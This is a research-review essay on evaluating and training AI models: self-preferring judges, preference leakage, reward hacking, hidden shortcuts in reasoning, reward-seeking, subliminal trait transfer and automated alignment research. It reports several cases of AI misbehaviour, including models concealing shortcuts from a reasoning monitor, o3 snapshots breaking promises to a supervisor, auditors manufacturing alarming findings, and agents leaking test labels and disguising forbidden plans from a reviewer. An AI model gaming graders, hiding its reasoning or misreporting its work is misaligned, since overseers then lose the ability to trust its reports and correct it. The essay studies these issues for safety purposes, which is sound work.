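The studies measure self-preference against different baselines. Suppose a model has been trained on false information that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy. It recommends the drug and, when acting as a judge, ranks that answer first because of the same error. Ansari and colleagues would record self-preference, because better-informed judges rank the answer lower. Roytburg and colleagues would record none if the judge rated the same bad advice from another model just as highly. The judge endorses bad advice under either measure, but the remedy depends on the cause. An ill-informed judge should be replaced with a better-informed one, whoever made it, but if the problem is favouritism towards its own work, the replacement needs to be an outsider.

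The task matters too. In Laurito's experiment, both descriptions of a product drew on the same facts, so a judge had little reason besides style to prefer its own. In medicine and programming, an answer also makes claims about what is correct, and a judge that would make the same claims will tend to approve of it. Żatuchin found a much larger own-model premium, 14.8 points, in a different experiment where models chose between a retrieved passage and one a model had written to answer a factual question. He points out that a model's own passage repeats the answer the model would give anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the model prefers the passage because it wrote it or because the passage matches its answer.

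Averages can also hide differences between weak and strong judges. Many of the models that Roytburg and colleagues tested were small. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the preference that remained on MMLU after applying their quality baseline rose from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 for the 72-billion-parameter one. A stronger judge makes fewer random choices, so its remaining mistakes may be more systematic. But strength doesn't fully explain the bias, because Claude Opus 5 gave the best medical answers and was much less biased than either OpenAI model. Ansari and colleagues did not use the quality baseline, so it is unclear how much of the bias they measured would remain after applying it.

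Some studies measure self-preference and others measure family preference. Pombal and colleagues report the two separately. On code, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to excuse its own failure as one from an unrelated model, and 12 times as likely to excuse one from its relative GPT-oss-120B. GPT-oss-120B was more lenient towards GPT-5's code than towards its own. Żatuchin could examine only one pair of models from the same company, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found no sign that either favoured the other. Judging by the more recent evidence, a developer may gain very little by having a model graded by its sibling instead of by itself.

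### Familiar text

Judges in most of these experiments did not know who had written each text, so something in the text must have influenced them. The leading explanation is *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given model. Text has low perplexity if the model would have given each successive word a high probability. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model because it chose likely words.

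*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared the choices of eight model judges with human votes on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

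Wataoka and colleagues could calculate perplexity only for open models. Most of these judges favoured low-perplexity text more strongly than people did, to a similar degree whether or not they had written it. Self-preference may therefore be a side effect of favouring familiar text. Awuni and colleagues found supporting evidence across families: judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word or piece of a word in answers from their own family as in answers from other families. When the researchers controlled for this, the statistical effect of family membership shrank by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because good writing might be both more predictable and more highly rated.

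In the rubric study, by contrast, Pombal and colleagues still found a self-preference ratio of 1.48 on code when they compared outputs with similarly low perplexity. Whether the judge recognised its own code made a bigger difference. The ratio was 1.88 when it did and 0.72 when it did not. Familiarity is probably part of the explanation, but correcting for perplexity alone would leave some of the bias.

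### When the judge's relative wrote the training data

A judge may favour a model from a different company if that model learned from the judge's writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained one copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers, and did the same with a Qwen model. Finally, the three models that had written the answers judged the trained models against each other.

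The *preference leakage score* measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge, relative to its average win rate under the two teachers. If each student won 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 40% when the other teacher did, the average would be 50% and the score would be 20%. The score was 23.6% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini but close to zero for the students of GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage doesn't occur with every pair of teachers.

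The score fell as the judge became less closely related to the teacher:

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different model in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score also depended on how the student learned. It fell to 5.2% when the teacher only chose the better of two existing answers instead of writing answers for the student to imitate. Leakage rose with the share of the training data that came from the related model, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared. Leakage was strongest on subjective questions and weakest on ones with definite answers, such as mathematics.

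The judges did no better than chance at identifying their own students' writing. But a small classifier could tell the three teachers' students apart 82% of the time, so the answers carried traces of the teacher. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits reduced leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Models can also pass on traits through data with no visible traces of the teacher.

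Relationships between models are hard to audit because most developers don't publish their training data. In one known case, GPT-5.4 both supplied training data for GPT-6 Astra and monitored its reasoning. The leakage experiment tested which answers judges prefer, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 missed any misbehaviour. But it suggests that developers should separately check the accuracy of any monitor that also helped write the training data.

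### Reducing the bias

Using a judge from another family is easy and removes the most direct conflict of interest. The evidence on sibling models suggests excluding the whole family, along with any model that supplied much of the training data. An outside judge can still share the mistakes of the model it grades, and it won't correct a preference that all models share. For example, a company comparing a model's writing with a person's can't rely on a rival's model to be neutral, because that model may also favor text written by models.

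A panel of judges from different families reduces the effect of each member's bias. Pombal and colleagues had five such judges vote on whether code passed its tests. On GPT-5's code, the self-preference ratio fell from 20 for GPT-5 alone to 4.2 for the panel. On IFEval, no member's improvement was statistically significant. The panels could not remove the bias completely because their members often wrongly passed the same failed criteria. GPT-5 also voted on its own work, which is easy to avoid by excluding a judge whenever a model from its family is a candidate. The make-up of the panel can matter a great deal. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel with ones in which one judge shared a family with a candidate, and 18.5% of the outcomes differed, though the judges' sensitivity to answer order probably caused some of this.

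Where a program can check the answer, it's better to run the program than to ask a judge. In the rubric study, judges sometimes made mistakes even on an objective criterion such as "no commas". Running tests on a piece of code also makes it irrelevant who wrote it. But many of the things companies most want to know, such as whether a model gave sensible medical advice or behaved deceptively, have no such test.

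For those questions, people have to check some of the judge's work. Li and colleagues used human verdicts to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on its outputs than wrongly favoured their opponents. The difference was 17.8 points. It was 18.3 with a prompt intended to reduce the bias, 18.7 when the answers were paraphrased, and 15.6 when GPT-4 was asked to reason step by step. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3. Without human verdicts, the researchers could not have told which of these methods worked.

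Human checks have their own problems. Awuni and colleagues hired three annotators with graduate training but had to exclude one for poor-quality work, and the other two agreed on only two thirds of the pairs. Detecting bias also takes many labels. Suppose a developer's judge wrongly favours its own family by 6.7 percentage points, the average that Awuni and colleagues found. If the rates being compared are near 50%, then under standard statistical assumptions the developer would need about 870 human-labelled comparisons involving the judge's family and another 870 involving other families. Checking a few dozen verdicts could expose an incompetent judge, but would probably miss a bias of this size.

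## When the checker's score becomes the training target

A biased judge does limited harm if a company uses it only to measure finished models, because the company can estimate the bias and adjust for it. The harm grows when the company trains a model on the judge's scores, because the model also learns behaviour that the judge rewards by mistake. The same can happen with any other *grader*, such as a reward model or an ordinary program. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend.

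### How training finds a grader's mistakes

Suppose a model answers a medical question many times. Half of its answers are correct, 49% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong but cite an impressive study that doesn't exist. A grader gives correct answers 8 points, ordinary wrong answers 3, and answers with the invented study 9. By most standards this is a good grader, because it scores a random correct answer higher than a random wrong one 98% of the time.

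Now the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n*. The program keeps an answer with the invented study whenever at least one of the n answers contains it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Answers written (n) | Average score of the kept answer | Kept answer is correct | Kept answer cites the invented study |
|---|---|---|---|
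| 1 | 5.6 | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 7.8 | 90% | 4% |
| 10 | 8.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 8.6 | 37% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.0 | almost never | almost always |

Selection helps a lot at first, and with six answers to choose from, the kept one is correct 93% of the time. With more than six, the kept answers get worse but their average score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the score would miss the decline.

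Reinforcement learning builds this kind of selection into the model. Suppose the developer trains the model to imitate its best-of-ten answers, then repeats the process with the new model. If the imitation is perfect, the invented study appears in 10% of answers after one round, 63% after two and nearly all after three. Real training moves in smaller steps, but it also makes high-scoring answers more common, so a rare mistake can become the model's normal behaviour.

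Developers often restrain this with a *KL penalty*, which reduces the reward as the model drifts away from its starting point. If training fully optimises the score minus this penalty, then

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. In the example, there is one answer with the invented study for every 50 correct ones, and it scores one point more. With β = 1, training multiplies these odds by e, or about 2.7, so there is one invented study for every 18 correct answers. With β = 0.25, it multiplies them by about 55, and the invented study becomes slightly more common than the correct answer. A strong penalty limits the damage from the grader's mistakes, but it also limits how much the model learns when the grader is right.

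The example also shows why a company can't measure a grader's error rate once, put it into the formula for false agreement, and rely on the result after training. The grader overrates only 2% of the wrong answers that the original model writes, but practically all of the wrong answers that best-of-100 selects.

Rosu and Wang (2026) ran into this problem in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to be a better *auditor*, a model that questions another model and looks for bad behaviour. They tried rewarding it for how concerning its findings were, and also tried a yes-or-no reward on target models whose instructions contained a planted behaviour. The auditor gamed both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it hadn't established.

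It helped to have a judge compare pairs of investigations of the same target instead of scoring each one alone, and to plant nothing in half of the training targets. On tests kept out of training, the resulting auditor matched Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, and raised almost no false alarms. Without those tests, a rising score could have meant that the auditor was improving or only that it was raising alarms more readily.

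### Averaging several reward models

One remedy is to train on the average score of several reward models, called an *ensemble*. In the medical example, suppose that one of three reward models gives the answer with the invented study 9 points and the other two give it 3. Its average is then 5, below the 8 points for a correct answer, so training no longer favours it. If all three models give it 9 points, the average is still 9 and training still favours it.

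Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished answers. They found that optimising against one reward model did not improve scores from another trained on the same data, so much of the apparent progress was specific to one grader. In some ensembles, the members started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed of the last training stage. In others, the members were pretrained with different seeds. Both kinds reduced the problem and outperformed single reward models, and the ensembles with separate pretraining did better. Some kinds of reward hacking still survived because every member made similar errors.

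As with a panel of judges, averaging reduces the reward models' independent errors but leaves any bias they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) extends this reasoning to the model that developers train on the scores. As an unbiased ensemble grows, the trained model approaches the one that a perfect reward would have produced. If the reward models share a bias, the trained model instead approaches the one that their biased average would produce. Adding more reward models of the same kind then makes the training more stable but doesn't make its target more accurate.

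### Google's penalty on written reasoning

A company can also spoil a check by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solutions with the typical features of reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

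The 61% refers to words, so it overstates the decline in openly discussed shortcuts. If the total number of shortcuts rose by 26%, the number the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Anyone who monitored the run by searching for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved.

A model in this position can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it in its reasoning. Training favours the second option because the model keeps the points that the shortcut earns. Google also examined a comparable run in which the scorer had no access to the reasoning, and mentions stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't establish that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which ordinary training on flawed exercises could also produce.

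Companies read a model's reasoning because it can reveal things the score misses. The reasoning is useful evidence partly because the model isn't rewarded for making it look good. Once a scorer penalises certain thoughts, the builder is training the model to produce better-looking evidence. The first section called this shared information. A more independent reader would not fix it, because a monitor from another company or a government inspector would be reading the same cleaned-up reasoning.

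Keeping the scorer away from the reasoning may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with open models that learned to cheat on their training exercises. When the researchers added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from the original, the models still cheated, but their written reasoning described solving the problem honestly. A likely explanation is that the original models rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty indirectly discouraged writing about it.

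It is also hard to know in advance how easily a model can adjust what it writes. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has more control over its reasoning than any current model, as measured by the CoTControl benchmark. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark did not yet exist.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

So far the model has learned particular tricks that a particular grader rewards. It could also learn, more generally, to work out what the grader rewards and do that. This is hard to detect from behaviour because, when the grader rewards what the developer intended, a model that pursues reward acts exactly like one that does what the developer intended.

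Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving models false information about their graders. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They began with harmless coding style choices, such as whether to put text in single or double quotes.

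They first described an imaginary world in which, say, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards double quotes while OpenAI's leadership prefers single quotes. A language model expanded each preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and training manuals. The researchers then trained one copy of the o3 snapshot on these documents, the way a model learns from ordinary text, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers counted how often each used double quotes. If the first copy used them 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour.

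The researchers used documents instead of putting the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve an odd claim in a prompt, or recognise it as a test. They also gave another party a conflicting preference, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that other people wanted the same thing. The documents described only what each party preferred and never showed a model acting on it, so there was no behaviour to copy. Other researchers had used similar documents to build a model with a hidden objective for auditors to find.

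Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

Across the o3 snapshots, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a broken promise, but weaker and less consistent on the other two main tests.

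The researchers also used the broken-promise task to study honesty. In this task, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete the job without that tool. One set of documents taught the model that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another set taught the reverse. The early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time after the first set and 24% after the second. For the late snapshot, the rates were 87% and 9%. In one transcript, the late snapshot recalled that leadership considered any broken promise a failure, worked out that the grader would run tests on the code, made the promise and then broke it.

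The late snapshot was already breaking its promise at a rate close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. It mostly stopped when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, but its honesty would depend on it continuing to think that a grader rewarded it. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where a model could falsify reports to regulators.

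The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and companies normally add safety training before release. For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result using the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and that a negative result on a new model could just mean the documents were unsuitable. But we would also expect a negative result if only some kinds of training produce reward-seeking.

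The research organisation Redwood Research trained two open models on coding exercises that they could pass by editing the tests. When Højmark and colleagues applied their method, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2. Flawed exercises may therefore teach a model more than the particular cheat they reward.

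Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, gives a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. A trick for one kind of login screen helps only with screens of that kind, whereas guessing what the grader will reward can help on almost every task. This complicates the usual advice to fix a narrow bad habit by training on a wider range of tasks.

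Reward-seeking also weakens held-out checks. If a test looks like a test, a model that never trained on it can still pass for the wrong reasons, by inferring what a grader would reward and behaving accordingly.

### Should some tests stay out of training forever?

Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa present the accidental run as an example of why. The main argument for making this rule absolute is that the damage is hard to notice, because a penalty can teach a model to conceal its shortcuts and so remove the evidence the company would use to detect the problem.

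If a developer learns from a held-out test that its model lies to users about tasks it failed to complete, releasing the model unchanged would be irresponsible. But once the developer trains the model until it passes, or goes back to an earlier snapshot that did better, the test is no longer held out.

Choosing a model by its test score can distort that score even when nobody trains on the test. A developer might test ten snapshots of a model on 200 scenarios and release the one with the lowest measured rate of misbehavior. If every snapshot actually misbehaves in 5% of situations, the released snapshot's measured rate will average about 2.8%. On 200 new scenarios, it would average 5%.

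Still, selection leaks much less information than training does. A choice among ten snapshots conveys at most log₂ 10 bits (about 3.3), and the developer can only pick a model that already exists. Training may use scores from millions of attempts and can produce behaviour that none of the snapshots had. A developer that has used a test only to select a model can get an unbiased estimate by retesting the model on fresh scenarios of the same kind. After training on the test, fresh scenarios may not be enough, because the model may have learned how to pass that kind of test.

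How the developer fixes a fault also matters. For Anthropic's login screens, a developer can supply the missing password or delete the exercise. Either fix uses what staff learned from reading the attempts, but it removes the reason to cheat. Penalising any reasoning that mentions guessing a password would leave that reason in place. Højmark and colleagues similarly warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach a reward-seeking model what graders want in that setting. They cite work by Schoen and colleagues in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

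Some faults have no obvious cause to remove, so developers would still like to use their monitors during training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) proposes a way to do this. When the monitor flags an attempt, the training software lets that attempt change only a small set of extra parameters. After training, the developer deletes those parameters, which removes much of what the model learned from the flagged attempts. The monitor never affects the reward, so training doesn't reward the model for hiding its behaviour from the monitor.

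Cloud tested the method with monitors that made systematic mistakes, on models with between 135 million and 8 billion parameters. Penalising the flagged attempts taught the models to cheat in ways that the monitor missed, and discarding those attempts also failed to prevent cheating. The new method reduced or stopped the cheating, and the models still improved at their intended tasks. These models are far smaller than frontier ones, although a related experiment used Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. Because the monitor's output determines what the model learns from each attempt, the monitor is still part of how the model is built, and the developer would need a different check to find out whether the method worked.

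### A workable rule

A model's written reasoning needs the strictest protection, because many other checks rely on it and a company can't replace it the way it can replace the questions in a test. The simplest safeguard is to give the software that computes the reward no access to the reasoning. Google's penalty reached the reasoning by mistake, so a policy against deliberately penalizing it would not have been enough. Before a large training run begins, someone should also test that the software can't access the reasoning.

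For other tests, a developer can divide the scenarios before training starts. The training team can use one set as often as it likes, knowing that the results will become too optimistic. Another set should stay with people outside the training team, who run it only for major decisions and record each use. If the model fails, they can tell the training team what kind of fault they found without handing over the scenarios. The team then fixes the data or exercises that caused the fault, and the next decision relies on new scenarios.

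The new scenarios should differ from the old ones in more than wording. If a model has learned to behave well whenever a supervisor asks it for a promise, another hundred such requests will not reveal much. Scenarios that resemble ordinary work are also better because they give a reward-seeking model fewer clues about what a grader might be looking for.

All of this takes many scenarios, because each decision uses some up and rare faults are hard to find with only a few. If a model passes all 300 scenarios in a final set, the developer can be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about 1% of such situations. A set of that size would probably have missed the sandbox breach that Anthropic's outside partner found in one of thousands of trials.

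## Models that help to train and align their successors

A developer that needs hundreds of new scenarios for every major decision will be tempted to have a model write them, and the most capable model available is often the predecessor of the one being tested. That predecessor can also write training examples for the new model, grade its answers and, more recently, do some of the research into making it safe.

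### From written principles to training data

Anthropic described an early version of this in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers, so they wrote a short list of principles and had a model apply them. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using one of the principles and rewrote it, and the researchers trained it to imitate the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers and picked the one that followed a principle more closely, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward model. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

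By 2026, developers were giving older models much more of the work of training and aligning their successors, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic for Claude Mythos 5.1. Models also design tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used an automated auditing tool called Petri. They supplied a description of each fault and a scoring guide. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then invented scenarios that might bring out the fault, held the conversations and judged the results.

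### Subliminal learning

Developers usually filter model-written data before training on it. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a trait can still pass from the model that wrote the data to the model trained on it, even when the filtered data contains no visible sign of the trait. They called this effect *subliminal learning*.

In their best-known experiment, the researchers used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as the teacher. In its system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation, they told it that it loved owls. They then asked it to continue lists of numbers and used a program to discard any reply that contained anything but numbers in the right format. Next, they trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training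 and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

The researchers also used a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. This time the filter also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Brodsky's IBM article *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, which includes an interview with Cloud, reports that traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning about maths problems.

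The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Number lists from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this, and a simplified version is short. Let J be the matrix that describes how a model's outputs on some input change when its parameters change slightly. Suppose the teacher differs from the shared starting model by a small parameter change Δ_T, so that its outputs differ by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small training step towards those outputs, and the training minimises squared error, its parameters change by

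Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T

where η is the step size. Multiplying this by the teacher's change shows how far the student moved in the teacher's direction:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the two models have different starting points, each has its own J and the argument fails. Even with a shared starting point, the theorem covers only one small step, which might barely move the student, so experiments have to show when the effect matters.

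### When a hidden trait gets through

Later experiments have reproduced subliminal learning but found it fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. During training, a system prompt told the student that it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student named the wolf in up to 98% of its answers. It did so about 13% of the time with no system prompt, not much above its original 9%, and less than 1% of the time with Qwen's default prompt.

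Nief and colleagues also attributed the transfer to the training method. *LoRA* reduces the computation needed for training by adding a small set of parameters and training only those, leaving the original ones fixed. Its *rank* determines how many parameters it adds. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They tuned the learning rate separately for each LoRA rank and found that transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters trained. Penalizing large parameter changes and using more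 unique examples also strengthened the effect, so LoRA is not the only cause. Training all the parameters seems to require far more data to transfer a trait, but a frontier developer may have that much.

Feng and colleagues also studied a related method that hides a bias in a selection of existing answer pairs. With this method, a stronger KL penalty increased the transfer. The last section described this penalty as a restraint on reward hacking, but this result means a developer can't assume that keeping a model close to its starting point is always the safe choice.

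Some traits don't transfer from teacher to student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the teacher's instruction acts much like a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar one. For four of the 16 animals they tried with a Qwen model, adding the vector directly never made the model prefer the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. This explanation also fits the need for teacher and student to share a base model, because different models represent the same concept differently. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the original method, with a prompted teacher, produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models and failed altogether for a more complex bias, the opinion that AI is superior to humans.

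A shared base model may not be strictly necessary. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. In a variant called *phantom transfer*, a bias, such as one towards the United Kingdom, passes between base models through answers to ordinary questions, even after a model judge told about the bias has removed suspicious answers. Later work found that judges and people can often still identify the bias from the remaining answers, so ordinary hints probably explain much of this transfer.

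### The habits that Gemini passes on

Love of owls is a contrived trait, and companies rarely train models on lists of numbers. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) is closer to normal practice. The researchers studied unwanted habits of Gemini models, including *date confusion*, in which a model denies that the year is 2026, and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test.

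They took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model, and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on several sets of answers to them. The student model showed both habits when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but largely did not when the answers came from Olmo's own training data or from the Chinese models Kimi and GLM. The prompts and the student were the same each time, so the difference came from the teacher's answers.

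Filtering did very little. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, at least one of the answers from Gemini or from Olmo's data mentioned a date. Deleting those cases left date confusion almost unchanged, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed it. The same happened with blackmail when the researchers deleted or replaced 540 cases that involved role play. They think that when they delete the obvious examples, the student generalises to those cases from the rest of Gemini's behaviour. They also doubt that this is simply subliminal learning, since the teacher and student had different starting points. A third habit, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended little on which model wrote the answers.

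A developer worried about inheritance should therefore think first about which model writes the data. Filtering the data with a model from another family would not have helped with the owl lists, which contained nothing for any reader to find. If a model from another family writes the answers, the teacher and student no longer share a base model, and in Google DeepMind's experiment this removed two bad habits. But a new teacher has habits of its own, and the students' scores tended to rise and fall with their teachers' scores. The developer would also need to avoid using models related to the new teacher to judge the student, because of preference leakage.

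### Claude as an alignment researcher

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude an open research problem: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one that makes mistakes. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. The models had to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer, and the researchers measured success as

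performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score after training on correct labels − weak teacher's score)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings, and recovered 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

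The 0.97 is probably optimistic. The agents never saw the correct labels for the test questions, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some changed their answer to a single question and resubmitted to see whether the score rose, which revealed the label. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and after they patched the system, the agents found new ones. The agents' best method also worked on new datasets in maths and coding, but another good one worked only in maths. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance.

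Chen and colleagues set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small open model. To make cheating harder, the researchers gave the agents scores on several benchmarks but never showed them the test questions, and they kept a further benchmark hidden. The top-ranked method improved the score on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

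The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had published on these faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed one. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Scores on a test of following instructions also fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten still passed the check for lost ability because it used only 200 test prompts, too few to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A company would want a much larger test before using any of these methods on a product.

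In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. But 65% was the best score on the same audit Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on, so a fresh test might give a lower figure. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning.

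Claude models also supervised much of the main experiment. Opus 4.8 read the agents' code before it ran and later reviewed their transcripts for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. In eight cases, agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. So a model can catch copies of itself breaking the rules, but the count would not include any habit that Opus 4.8 doesn't recognise as cheating.

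### Judging the work or trusting the researcher

In both experiments, a score measured how well the agents were doing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that much alignment research is harder to evaluate, and that this could prevent AI from doing it well even if the AI has no hidden aims. He describes two ways to evaluate such research. People can judge the output by reading it and checking its claims, perhaps with help from other models. They can also judge the process that produced it by assessing whether the AI is trustworthy, for example by studying its internal activity or its behaviour on problems with known answers.

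People normally judge work both by inspecting it and by considering who produced it. Someone who can't check a physics textbook may still trust it because physicists wrote it. We can also usually assume that a human colleague is trying to do good research rather than just to please us. We need evidence before we assume the same of an AI, and without that evidence we have to inspect its work more closely.

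How well people can inspect the work depends on its type. Work is easiest to check when the task has a clear number to improve. Experimental science requires more judgement, but a wrong interpretation usually makes predictions that another experiment can test. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating such work, and that much alignment research is of this kind. Conceptual research, such as deciding whether a safety argument has left out an important danger, is harder to check because there may be no experiment or proof to settle it. People can only think and argue about it, and Carlsmith cites the lasting disagreements in philosophy and futurism as evidence that this often doesn't settle much.

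He is still cautiously optimistic. AI systems could first automate the experimental work, including research on how to evaluate and understand AI systems, and people could use the results to decide how far to trust AI on conceptual questions. He also notes that companies have commercial reasons to solve the general problem, because they want AI to do other sciences too.

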